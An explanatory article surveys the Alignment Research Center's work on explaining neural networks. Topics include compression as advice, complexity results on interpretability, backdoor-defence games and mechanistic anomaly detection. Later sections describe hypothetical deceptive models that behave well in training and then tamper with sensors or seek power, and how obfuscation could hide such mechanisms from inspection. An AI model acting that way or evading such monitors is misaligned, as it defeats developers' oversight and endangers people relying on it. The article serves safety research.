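In 2025 ARC suggested that π could be a compressed version of the network. A program is an efficient compression if it is significantly shorter than the network and can rebuild it in time proportional to the network's size. For example, a table of 1,000 × 1,000 weights might come from multiplying each of 1,000 numbers by each of another 1,000. A program could then rebuild the million weights from 2,000 numbers.

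Under the proposal, researchers would first find an estimator that needs no advice but works only on networks that can't be efficiently compressed. For any other network, π would be the compressed version, and a program would check that π can be used to rebuild the network before applying the same estimator to π. ARC hopes that anything that can't be compressed will behave much like a random network, because any structure that would make the estimator inaccurate would also allow a shorter description. ARC was unsure whether an explaining algorithm could learn the compression during training, but thought the idea worth exploring.

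Mike Winer's 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center still gives compression as the best guess, and adds two ideas from information theory, Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, even though they have no interesting structure and can be described simply as random. Sophistication measures only the structure, and is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which the given string looks like a random member.

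Suppose we write down each of 500,000 coin flips twice. The million-bit string has a complexity of about 500,000 bits, but its sophistication is tiny, because "every bit appears twice" is enough to describe the set of such strings. In the ten-bit example, the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter is the same kind of structure, and the 1,024 outputs correspond to the coin flips.

Any unusual property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. If only one in 2^20 possible networks has some easily stated property, a program could list the networks with that property and select the right one by its position in the list, which takes 20 fewer bits than specifying it directly. But for a network of any substantial size, this program would run for longer than the age of the universe, so it would be useless as advice. Winer is therefore interested in versions of these measures that limit the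 program's running time. He says ARC has noticed that when a mechanistic estimator fails, one of these time-limited measures tends to be involved.

His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It had no training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is enough to reproduce all its weights. But this program takes as long to run as the original training. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of a series of programs, starting with this one, each longer and faster than the last.

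He also describes this as a way to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. AlphaZero's weights may be typical of what self-play produces, even though they would be extremely unusual as a random list of numbers. If the advice describes that process, an estimator could treat the weights as typical of it, much as ARC's existing estimators treat a random network.

A description of this kind resembles a record of training. Winer believes that developers will have to monitor training to get reliable advice, because cryptographic obfuscation could make it impossible to recover the structure from finished weights. The advice would include everything the model learned, whether a scientific fact, such as that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in a type of Go position. If the model's plan to cause harm relied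 on such a fact, the estimator could take it into account. Some people ask Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is inherently honest. He calls this "very loosely correct", but expects that developers would use the second model to align the first and then deploy the first, for economic reasons.

These ideas are not yet a method. Winer says this part of ARC's work contains many half-baked thoughts, which he attributes to the lack of "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He says that finding good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". ARC has described how advice would help with the ten-bit circuit, but a person supplied the structure in that case. It has no complete example in which an algorithm finds non-trivial structure in a trained network, writes it down as advice and uses it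 to produce better estimates.

### The record of mathematics and physics

Without such an example, the case that explanations can be found with about as much compute as training takes rests mainly on what people have managed to explain in the past. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers computer experiments such as simulating billiard balls or testing whether a simple search algorithm solves random logic problems. A first attempt to predict the result by analysis is often badly wrong. For example, the algorithm might succeed 99% of the time when the analysis predicted 1%. But he says people have eventually understood the system well enough in essentially every case for their analysis to roughly agree with the experiment.

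Language models are an exception. GPT-5.6 solves most maths problems drawn at random from a simple distribution, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. Christiano hypothesises that such models differ from other computations only in being much more complicated.

This record is mainly evidence that explanations exist. To argue that finding them is practical, Christiano points out that mathematicians working by hand found thousands of interesting phenomena and then reliably explained them. Researchers now use gradient descent to find much more complicated phenomena, and he hopes they can also use it to find explanations, once they know how to set up the search. He describes this as a hypothesis about how the effort needed to find phenomena and the effort needed to explain them grow with scale.

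However, the record is a biased sample, because textbooks are full of phenomena that someone has explained, and mathematicians prefer to work on problems they expect to solve. People working by hand can also notice only relatively simple phenomena. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit, so it may find phenomena that are much harder to explain.

Explaining something "by hand" can also take very different amounts of work. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, but physicists had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957. They still have no agreed explanation for the superconductors Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered in 1986, which work at much higher temperatures. Physicists would consider an explanation a success even if it took a hundred times as much work as the discovery. An AI developer in the same position would have to spend a hundred times the cost of training.

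Even a good record of explaining small discoveries would not show that large ones can be explained. Suppose the work needed to explain a discovery grows as the square of the work needed to find it. A discovery that takes 10 units of work to find would take 100 to explain, which a determined group of people could manage, but one that takes a million would take a trillion. The history of mathematics contains only discoveries at the small end of this range.

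Language models would also require far more explanation than any mathematical phenomenon. They learn most of their structure in pre-training, the long first stage in which they predict text. Later stages change how a model behaves but build on this structure, so developers could not explain only the later stages. An explaining algorithm would have to keep up with training from the beginning, and anything it missed early on could make later changes harder to describe. Christiano also wants the advice to include all the structure that the model learns, so the algorithm could not save work by explaining only part of it.

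The explaining algorithm does, however, have access to the network's complete history. A developer can record every weight at every step of training, whereas physicists had to work out what happens inside a superconductor from indirect measurements. Each step of gradient descent usually changes the network only slightly, so if structure builds up gradually, the algorithm may need to add only a little each time. This is a better reason for optimism than the historical record, but it assumes that small changes to the weights require only small changes to the advice. Christiano needed the same assumption for local search in 2022, and ARC has not yet established it.

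### Christiano's estimate

In 2022 Christiano called it plausible that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. By 2026 he gave less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and described this as a much riskier bet than that explanations exist. Higher odds are hard to justify while ARC has no complete example, even for a small network.

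He gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which also include answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. ARC would have to achieve them before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. If its approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

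## What computational hardness results rule out

Complexity theorists have proved that many questions about neural networks are too hard for any practical algorithm, usually by assuming that P ≠ NP or that certain cryptographic methods are secure. Each theorem covers a particular question and a particular class of networks, and most concern only the worst case, so these results do not rule out all automatic explanation.

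### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is the broadest result and needs no unproved assumption. It covers questions about what a program computes, such as "does this program ever output 1?" No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Given any program Q, we can write another that runs Q silently and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly when Q stops, so an algorithm that always answered the question about outputs correctly could also tell whether any program stops.

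A neural network with inputs of limited length avoids this problem. It always stops after a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, so running it on all of them would answer any question about its outputs. For a model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take about 10^4,700 runs, too many to finish in any realistic amount of time.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if a model can run for an unlimited time with unlimited external memory, because such a system can simulate any program. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so a particular program may still be explainable.

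### A logic formula inside a network

For finite networks, what matters is how the work grows with the network's size. A small example shows why it can grow very quickly. Let a, b and c each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and consider a formula with two clauses that must both hold:

- At least one of a, b and c is true.
- Either a is false, or b is false, or c is true.

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Three such units can compute the formula:

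- u = ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if the first clause fails, and 0 otherwise.
- v = ReLU(a + b − c − 1) is 1 if the second clause fails, and 0 otherwise.
- The output, ReLU(1 − u − v), is 1 if both clauses hold, and 0 otherwise.

This network outputs 1 on six of the eight possible inputs. In the same way, we can turn any formula with m clauses of three terms each into a network with m + 1 units. A program that could tell whether a given network ever outputs 1 could therefore tell whether the corresponding formula can be true. That problem, 3-SAT, is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and is as hard as any problem in NP. So deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and weights of only −1, 0 and 1. A formula with 300 variables has about 10^90 combinations of values, and every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some formulas.

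The result leaves open how hard it is to estimate how often the network outputs 1. Each clause fails on one eighth of inputs, so an estimator that assumes the clauses are independent would give (7/8)², or about 77%, when the true figure is 75%. For 1,000 clauses it would give about 10^-58. It may be very hard to determine whether the true figure is exactly zero, but if it is, an error of 10^-58 would rarely matter. A missed connection between clauses could still make the estimate badly wrong.

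### Explaining a single prediction

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain the predictions of different kinds of model. They imagine a journal that uses a model to screen papers. Suppose the model rejects every paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point, whatever its other features. Those two features are a "sufficient reason" for the rejection.

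The comparison covers linear models (which apply a threshold to a weighted sum of features), ReLU networks, and a class of models that includes decision trees. All features and predictions are 0 or 1.

| Question about a prediction | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features change the prediction? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
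| Are these features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs give a 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ contains problems that would be in NP if a program could solve any NP problem in one step. Theorists believe Σ₂ is harder than NP, and that #P, which contains problems of counting solutions, is harder still.

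The proof for the first question uses a puzzle about graphs, which asks whether we can choose at most k points so that every line touches a chosen point. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one input per point, which outputs 1 exactly when the chosen points touch every line. With no points chosen, it outputs 0. Deciding whether changing at most k inputs can turn that 0 into a 1 therefore solves the puzzle, which is NP-complete. Finding a small sufficient reason is harder because there are exponentially many sets of features, and checking just one is coNP-complete.

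The counting question is the closest to what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants, because the count determines the network's average output. Barceló and colleagues show that for ReLU networks, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the count to within a small percentage of its true value. Such an algorithm would have to return zero exactly when the count is zero, so it would solve 3-SAT. But sampling can easily estimate the count as a share of all inputs, to within a fixed number of percentage points. The theorem is therefore an obstacle only to estimating how often rare outputs occur.

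These questions are hard even for networks with a few layers. Using a more refined theory and a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues also show that the question about changing k features is strictly harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for ones with 6. They acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and may not reflect how hard networks are to interpret in practice.

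Explaining everything a model does can be easier than explaining one prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that, for ReLU networks, finding the smallest set of features that determines the prediction on every input is coNP-complete, while finding the smallest set that determines the prediction on one given input is Σ₂-complete.

A single prediction can have many smallest sufficient reasons, which are the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the output. If a model outputs the majority value of its 11 binary features and all of them are 1, any six guarantee the output, so there are 462 such sets. With 101 features there are about 2 × 10^29. But only one smallest set determines the output on every input, and it contains all the features, because each of them sometimes matters. Bassan and colleagues prove that this set is always unique.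 An algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and dropping, in any order, each one that the remaining features make unnecessary. This takes only one check per feature, although each check is coNP-complete for a ReLU network. The set that covers every input is easier to find than a smallest set for a single input in ReLU networks, but harder in linear models.

Later papers apply complexity theory to more kinds of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies models that combine several simpler ones. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) study models that add up a separate contribution from each feature.

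All these explanations are about a model's inputs, not its internal structure, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same sufficient reasons. The theorems therefore don't directly show how hard it is to find the kind of explanation ARC wants.

### Finding small network circuits

A circuit is the subset of a network's components said to produce a behaviour, which is closer to what ARC is looking for. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also apply to finding individual neurons in language models.

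A network circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed. It can be sufficient for a given input or for all possible inputs. The table shows the main results.

| Task | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient network circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
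| Find at most k neurons that carry one input's output over to other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include part of every sufficient network circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any k neurons from a given group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient network circuit and one neuron it can't do without | polynomial time | unknown |
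| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another | polynomial time | unknown |

The third task corresponds to "patching", in which researchers run the network on one input and copy some of the resulting neuron values into a run on another input.

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if its difficulty comes from a number that is small in practice. In the graph puzzle, the time grows as 2^k but only in proportion to the size of the graph, so a large graph is manageable when k is 10. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a sufficient network circuit almost certainly remains hard even when the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the weights and the network circuit itself are all small. Trying every set of five neurons in a network of a million would take about 8 × 10^27 attempts, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth as the sets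 get larger.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out five kinds of approximation for many of these tasks. For example, no efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient network circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and no efficient randomised algorithm can find the smallest with high probability for every network. They rule out an efficient algorithm that fails on only a small number of cases, but this is much weaker than showing that typical cases are hard, because an algorithm could fail on a vast number of networks and still work on every network that anyone trains.

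The tractable tasks have weaker requirements. One is to find a circuit that is sufficient for the network's output and contains one neuron known to be indispensable, though many of its other neurons may do nothing useful. Such a circuit can be found by listing the neurons and removing more and more of them from the top. If the complete network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, removing one more neuron must make the output wrong at some point in the list. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point, in about 20 runs for a million neurons. Checking whether an output survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a group is also manageable if the group is small, since 20 neurons have only about a million subsets.

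Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing methods. A well-known automated method removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding network circuits with one indispensable neuron. These circuits can look right on the tested inputs but still contain superfluous neurons or fail on other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the same problem and aims for automated discovery with provable guarantees.

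Most of the hard tasks require finding a small set of neurons. Without a limit on size, finding a sufficient network circuit is trivial, because the whole network is one. ARC allows its explanation to be about as large as the network, so these theorems count mainly against short explanations that people could read. ARC's problem may still be hard, because the whole network counts as an explanation only if an estimator can derive the network's behaviour from it.

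### A short explanation that nobody can find

Cryptographic tools can be used to build networks that have a short explanation, but one that no feasible search can find. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a random one. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

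Let G be a generator that turns 256-bit seeds into 512-bit strings. We can build a network that stores a 512-bit string y in its weights, applies G to a 256-bit input, and outputs 1 if the result equals y and 0 otherwise. This is possible because G is equivalent to a Boolean circuit, and Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network in polynomial time.

Suppose someone produced y by applying G to a random seed s. The network then outputs 1 on input s and probably on no other input. The seed is a 256-bit explanation of why the network can output 1, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

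If y is instead a random string, the chance that any input gives a 1 is at most 2^-256, about 10^-77, because G can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^512 possible strings. A polynomial-time algorithm that found the seed whenever there was one could therefore distinguish the generator's strings from random ones, which we assumed is impossible. The same reasoning rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a modest fraction of the seeds, so finding the seed is hard for typical networks of this kind, not just in the worst case.

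The example is less damaging to ARC than it may seem. Christiano's argument about the resources that explanations require concerns behaviour that people have noticed, and nobody testing this network would ever see a 1. The string y also has no detectable regularity that requires the seed as an explanation, because a feasible test that found one would distinguish y from a random string. But this defence doesn't cover every hidden reason, because a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors.

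### What obfuscation hides

An obfuscator could hide a network's mechanism even when its behaviour is easy to observe. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a polynomial-time program that uses random bits to rewrite a Boolean circuit and meets two conditions:

- The rewritten Boolean circuit computes the same function as the original.
- If two Boolean circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

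Suppose one network adds two numbers digit by digit, and another of the same size looks up the answer in a table. If they always give the same answers, then once both are obfuscated, no feasible inspection of the weights can reveal which method a network uses. Cryptographers have constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but known constructions are far too slow for practical use.

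Mike Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center describes a stronger guarantee, in which inspecting the program reveals only its inputs and outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, because some programs reveal a secret to anyone who has any working version of their code. But Winer's conclusion that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case needs only the weaker guarantee. If some equivalent network of the same size conceals its mechanism, the obfuscated version must conceal it too. Otherwise, anyone could obfuscate that network and learn the mechanism from the result.

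This result rules out a method that recovers the mechanism of every network from its weights alone. It doesn't show that training ever produces an obfuscated network, or that an estimator must distinguish between two equivalent mechanisms. If the estimator only has to predict the average output, the correct answer is the same for both networks.

### Detecting when hidden behaviour is active

In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that nobody could find by examining the model in a feasible amount of time. Developers might still be able to detect the behaviour when a particular input triggers it. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues) formalises this detection problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

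The game uses a class F of functions that give a 0 or 1 for each n-bit input:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function, f*, from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger.
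5. The defender, who can examine the function's full description and run it on samples from D, must say which pair it is.

F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would only need two functions that differ on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

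If the defender has unlimited computing time, its best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, this is similar to the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is d, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no strategy can reduce the probability of losing below 15dε by more than a constant factor.

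The defender learns several new functions, each from fresh samples of the function provided, and takes their majority vote on the given input. If the vote disagrees with the function provided, the defender reports a trigger. In the numerical example, each new function would be learned from 200,000 samples, and the chance that f and f* differ on any of them is at most 20%. The new functions therefore tend to match the original function's output.

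This strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class "efficiently defendable" if a polynomial-time strategy works whenever ε is small enough, and they prove three main results about such strategies:

- If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in a class from random examples, the class is efficiently defendable. The converse fails, at least in a model where programs can consult a random function.
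- If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- Polynomial-size decision trees are efficiently defendable when all inputs are equally likely, and the defence takes about as long as running the tree once.

The defence for decision trees doesn't involve learning. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If it checks 17 different bits on the way to a leaf, only one input in 2^17, or about 131,000, reaches that leaf. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender reports a trigger whenever an input reaches a leaf at least 17 bits deep. A random input gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time, because there are at most 1,000 such leaves and the input has at most a 1 in 131,000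 chance of reaching each one.

If ε is below one in 10 billion, the trigger must reach such a leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, because if both leaves were shallower, the two trees would disagree on more than that fraction of inputs. The trigger was chosen at random, so it probably reached a shallow leaf in the original tree and therefore a deep one in the altered tree.

This is a small example of what ARC wants, because the defender examines how the function computed its answer without running it on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic and have few other examples. They note that a natural extension, flagging inputs that produce unusual patterns at individual logic gates, can fail. It is also unknown whether Boolean circuits of small depth are efficiently defendable.

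The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to an aligned model, the altered function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to a sign that the model is no longer in training. Unlike a random trigger, such a sign would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it was in training. Learning a new model from samples might also produce deception for the same reason that the first training run did. The positive theorems may therefore offer less protection than they seem to.

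### Trained networks may be easier than the worst case

The hardness results may not apply to trained networks, because gradient descent may never produce the networks that make these problems hard. 3-SAT is a good precedent. No one has found an algorithm that is fast on all formulas, yet programs routinely solve very large formulas that arise in engineering. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could use such programs to search for network circuits that are sufficient on a given input, since this problem is NP-complete.

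The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction. It finds informal obfuscation much more plausible, because researchers still understand little of most trained networks. But the difficulty people have with current tools is not evidence about what a program could find.

Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes these searches easy, but think the evidence so far points the other way. They cite experiments in which different methods found different network circuits for the same task, or found circuits that failed on inputs that hadn't been tested. These results show that current methods are unreliable, but not that the problem is hard on trained networks, because a better method might succeed. Much of this evidence also comes from searches for small network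 circuits, which ARC doesn't need to find.

A weak theoretical argument also supports optimism. Training has to find a network in a feasible amount of time, so gradient descent may be able to reach only an efficiently learnable class of networks. If so, a theorem that efficiently learnable classes are efficiently defendable implies that this class has a defence against random triggers. But nobody has shown that the networks developers train belong to such a class, and the defence relies on learning a new function, so it is unconvincing against deception.

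### Approximate answers may be enough

ARC needs only an estimate that matches sampling, not the smallest network circuit or an exact count. None of the theorems above rules out such an estimate. The results on approximation concern the size of a network circuit or the percentage error in a count, and Adolfi and colleagues list approximating the network's output as a question for future work.

Rare failures are harder to estimate usefully, because the error must be small compared with the failure rate. In the pseudorandom generator example, an estimator with no information about the seed would treat each input's 512-bit result as random and estimate the probability of a 1 as 2^-512. If y came from the generator, the true probability is 2^-256, which is 2^256 times larger but still far too small to matter.

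With a 40-bit seed and an 80-bit string, the estimator would predict a failure probability of 2^-80 when the true probability is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. A widely used AI system might well receive a trillion inputs. If the generator has no weakness, no method finds the seed much faster than trying up to a trillion seeds, and sampling would need about as many runs to find a failure. So an estimator that is given only the finished weights can't beat sampling on every network with rare failures, unless it also gets suitable advice.

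This example doesn't refute ARC's matching sampling principle. The principle requires only that a short piece of advice exists, and that advice can contain the seed. The principle also measures error against the variation in the network's output, so it allows an estimate of 2^-80 when the correct value is 2^-40, unless the estimator has enough time to run the network about a trillion times. The example does show that estimating rare failures depends on where the advice comes from.

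### What the training record could reveal

A record of training might provide advice that is infeasible to extract from the finished weights. If training itself chose the seed and computed y from it, a complete record would contain the seed. A record of how a program was obfuscated would likewise contain the original program. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their theorem on Boolean circuits. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger.

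These examples support Winer's view that developers will have to monitor training, but they don't show that monitoring is enough. In each example, the secret appears in the training record in a form that anyone who knows the construction can recognise. Gradient descent leaves a record of billions of small changes to the weights, and nobody has a general method for turning this record into the advice that ARC's train-and-explain conjecture requires.

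Some structure may also come from outside the record. If the training data contains y but not the seed s, the record doesn't reveal s. This may be harmless, because the network hasn't learned s either, and an explanation could take y as a fact about the data. The problem is more serious if a developer starts from a network someone else trained, or copies the behaviour of another AI system. The network could then inherit a mechanism whose origin the developer never observed.

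The Alignment Research Center suggests testing the idea on a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation. A proof that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are efficiently defendable in this version would be much stronger evidence for the idea than the current examples, while a proof of the opposite would be a serious setback for the plan to watch training.

### What a stronger hardness result would have to show

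None of these theorems is about networks that gradient descent produces from realistic data. A hardness result that did threaten ARC's plan would need several parts:

- It would have to specify a distribution of trained networks by fixing an architecture, a source of data and a training algorithm, with random choices for the initial weights and examples.
- It would have to define success, for example as estimating certain average outputs at least as accurately as sampling.
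- It would have to show that adequate advice exists for these networks. Otherwise it would be a result about whether explanations exist and not about the difficulty of finding them.
- It would have to prove that every algorithm with a computing budget similar to that of training fails on a substantial fraction of the networks. Failure on a few strange ones would not be enough.
- It would have to give the algorithm the full training record, since a result about finished weights alone would leave train-and-explain untouched.

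Such a proof would almost certainly rely on an unproved assumption, as cryptography does. Precise claims about typical instances already exist for simpler objects. For example, the Alignment Research Center cites the conjecture that no polynomial-time test can distinguish a random reversible Boolean circuit of modest depth from a completely random shuffle of its inputs. Nobody appears to have stated a comparable claim about explaining trained networks.

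The data would also have to be realistic. A theorem about networks trained on constructed cryptographic puzzles would refute any conjecture that covers all training algorithms and data, as ARC's current one does. But we would learn much less from it about a language model trained on ordinary text, and ARC could respond by restricting its conjecture to more natural data.

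## Telling apart two mechanisms behind the same behaviour

An explanation that correctly predicts a network's average behaviour may not show why the network gave a particular output. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the last step of ARC's 2022 plan, is an attempt to explain individual outputs.

### From an explanation to an alarm

Christiano described the method in a November 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center, using the version of the camera case in which a network predicts footage of a diamond in a vault. A program finds an explanation, π, of why the network so often predicts this footage on trusted data, which comes from situations where developers are sure that the diamond stayed put. When the network predicts the same footage on a new input, the program measures how much of the prediction π explains, and flags the input if π explains too little.

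Let f(x) be some measure of the network's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks in the predicted footage, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the program has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted data. The aim is to detect when the network processes an input in an unusual way, even though the input itself may look normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

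Suppose the explanation π is that the picture of the diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so π no longer applies. Christiano argues that this holds even for a fake that matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because they resist small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that ends in the same arrangement.

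A real network would probably have many reasons for one prediction, and some of them might involve tampering even on carefully chosen data. Suppose four reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the safe-looking predictions. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that bad ones account for at most 0.2%. So they assume that any set of reasons covering at least 99.8% could be the complete set of good ones. Only two sets qualify, one with all four reasons and one without the rarest. If a new prediction depends on the rarest reason, the smaller set can't explain it, and the program flags the prediction. A prediction that depends on the 9.9% reason passes, because both sets include it.

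This rule can also flag ordinary inputs. If the network had 1,000 equally common reasons, each would account for 0.1%, which is below the 0.2% limit, so the developers could leave out any one of them and every prediction would be flagged. Christiano considers such errors manageable, since developers could lower the limit by preparing cleaner data. He cares more that the program can only drop whole mechanisms, because if it could pick out individual cases, it could always exclude the new input while still covering the trusted data.

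### False alarms on harmless novelty

A diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data includes no attempted thefts, a successful defence is a new reason for the diamond to look safe, and the program may flag it just as it flags tampering. Christiano acknowledged this problem in the essay, and one reader thought it would be the typical case. The reader's example was a new cancer drug, which can't cure patients for the usual reason if no drug has cured them before. Christiano answered that the patient should look healthy on camera for the usual reason, even if they are healthy for a new reason.

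To make that distinction, he suggested combining two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On the trusted data, the two readings agree because both depend on the diamond being there, and any acceptable explanation must include this connection. On a new input, the program looks for an acceptable explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of their agreement. If a thief has tampered with both sensors, the tampering can explain each reading without explaining why they agree, so the program flags the input. If a new defence saved the diamond, any explanation of the readings must include the diamond being safe, which also explains why they agree. Christiano postponed work on this idea because it depends on details of how explanations work.

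David Matolcsi doubts that anyone can set the right boundary between the usual explanation and tampering. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, an AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that a program could accept this as the usual explanation and still flag tampering. He also expects frequent false alarms from much smaller changes, such as a robber using a slightly different drill. His former colleagues expected false alarms only from stranger events. Matolcsi admits that this disagreement may not be meaningful while nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

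In 2025 Matolcsi described another ARC proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI system alters only one of two cameras, their pictures contradict each other. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond may be lost, but both cameras will then show an empty vault. Developers could therefore remove parts of a proposed plan and check whether the predicted pictures still agree. A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 subsets, though Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this. He sees a more serious problem when the robber is also trying to tamper with the cameras. An honest AI system would protect every camera, but half of its plan would leave some exposed, and the contradictory pictures would make the honest plan look like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no solution to this. He likes experiments of this kind but doesn't see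 why they need heuristic arguments, since developers could delete parts of the input or add noise to the network.

### Detecting a change of strategy

Christiano also hoped to use the method against deceptive alignment. He imagines a network that wants as many paperclips as possible and predicts videos accurately during training because it must to survive. Once deployed, it starts giving wrong answers that help it take power. Its answers in training vary with its beliefs about the videos, while the later ones vary with its strategy, so the mechanism is different even if it uses the same parts of the network. If the method flagged such an answer, developers could shut the system down, evaluate the case with a slow process they trust, and add it to the training data. A reader worried that this would teach the network to avoid being flagged. Christiano answered that a network that learned quickly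 would need few such corrections before it stopped attempting takeovers, but this doesn't rule out that it would learn to avoid being flagged instead.

Matolcsi objects that a scheming network behaves well and later betrays its developers for the same reason, which is to gain the most power in the long run. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would catch the betrayal but also flag many harmless events, while a broad one might miss the betrayal. It may also be impossible to collect trusted data that is varied enough to be useful but contains no small acts of subversion.

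ARC often worked on a simpler case, which Matolcsi calls safe distillation, where nobody has to decide what counts as unusual. Developers have a slow model T that they trust, and train a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which U disagrees with T. The detector has to find anomalies in about the time U takes to run, which is too short to run T. Matolcsi thinks even this is hopeless in the worst case. If U is a strong chess network and T searches every possible continuation of the game, the two will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how to match U's neurons with parts of T's search. Without such a match, he sees no way for T to help detect anomalies.

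### Explanation and discrimination

In his December 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano separated two conjectures about actions that keep people safe (good actions) and actions that tamper with sensors so that people merely look safe (bad actions):

- **Tractability of explanation:** we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones.
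- **Tractability of discrimination:** we can efficiently find a discriminator, a program that tells good actions from bad ones.

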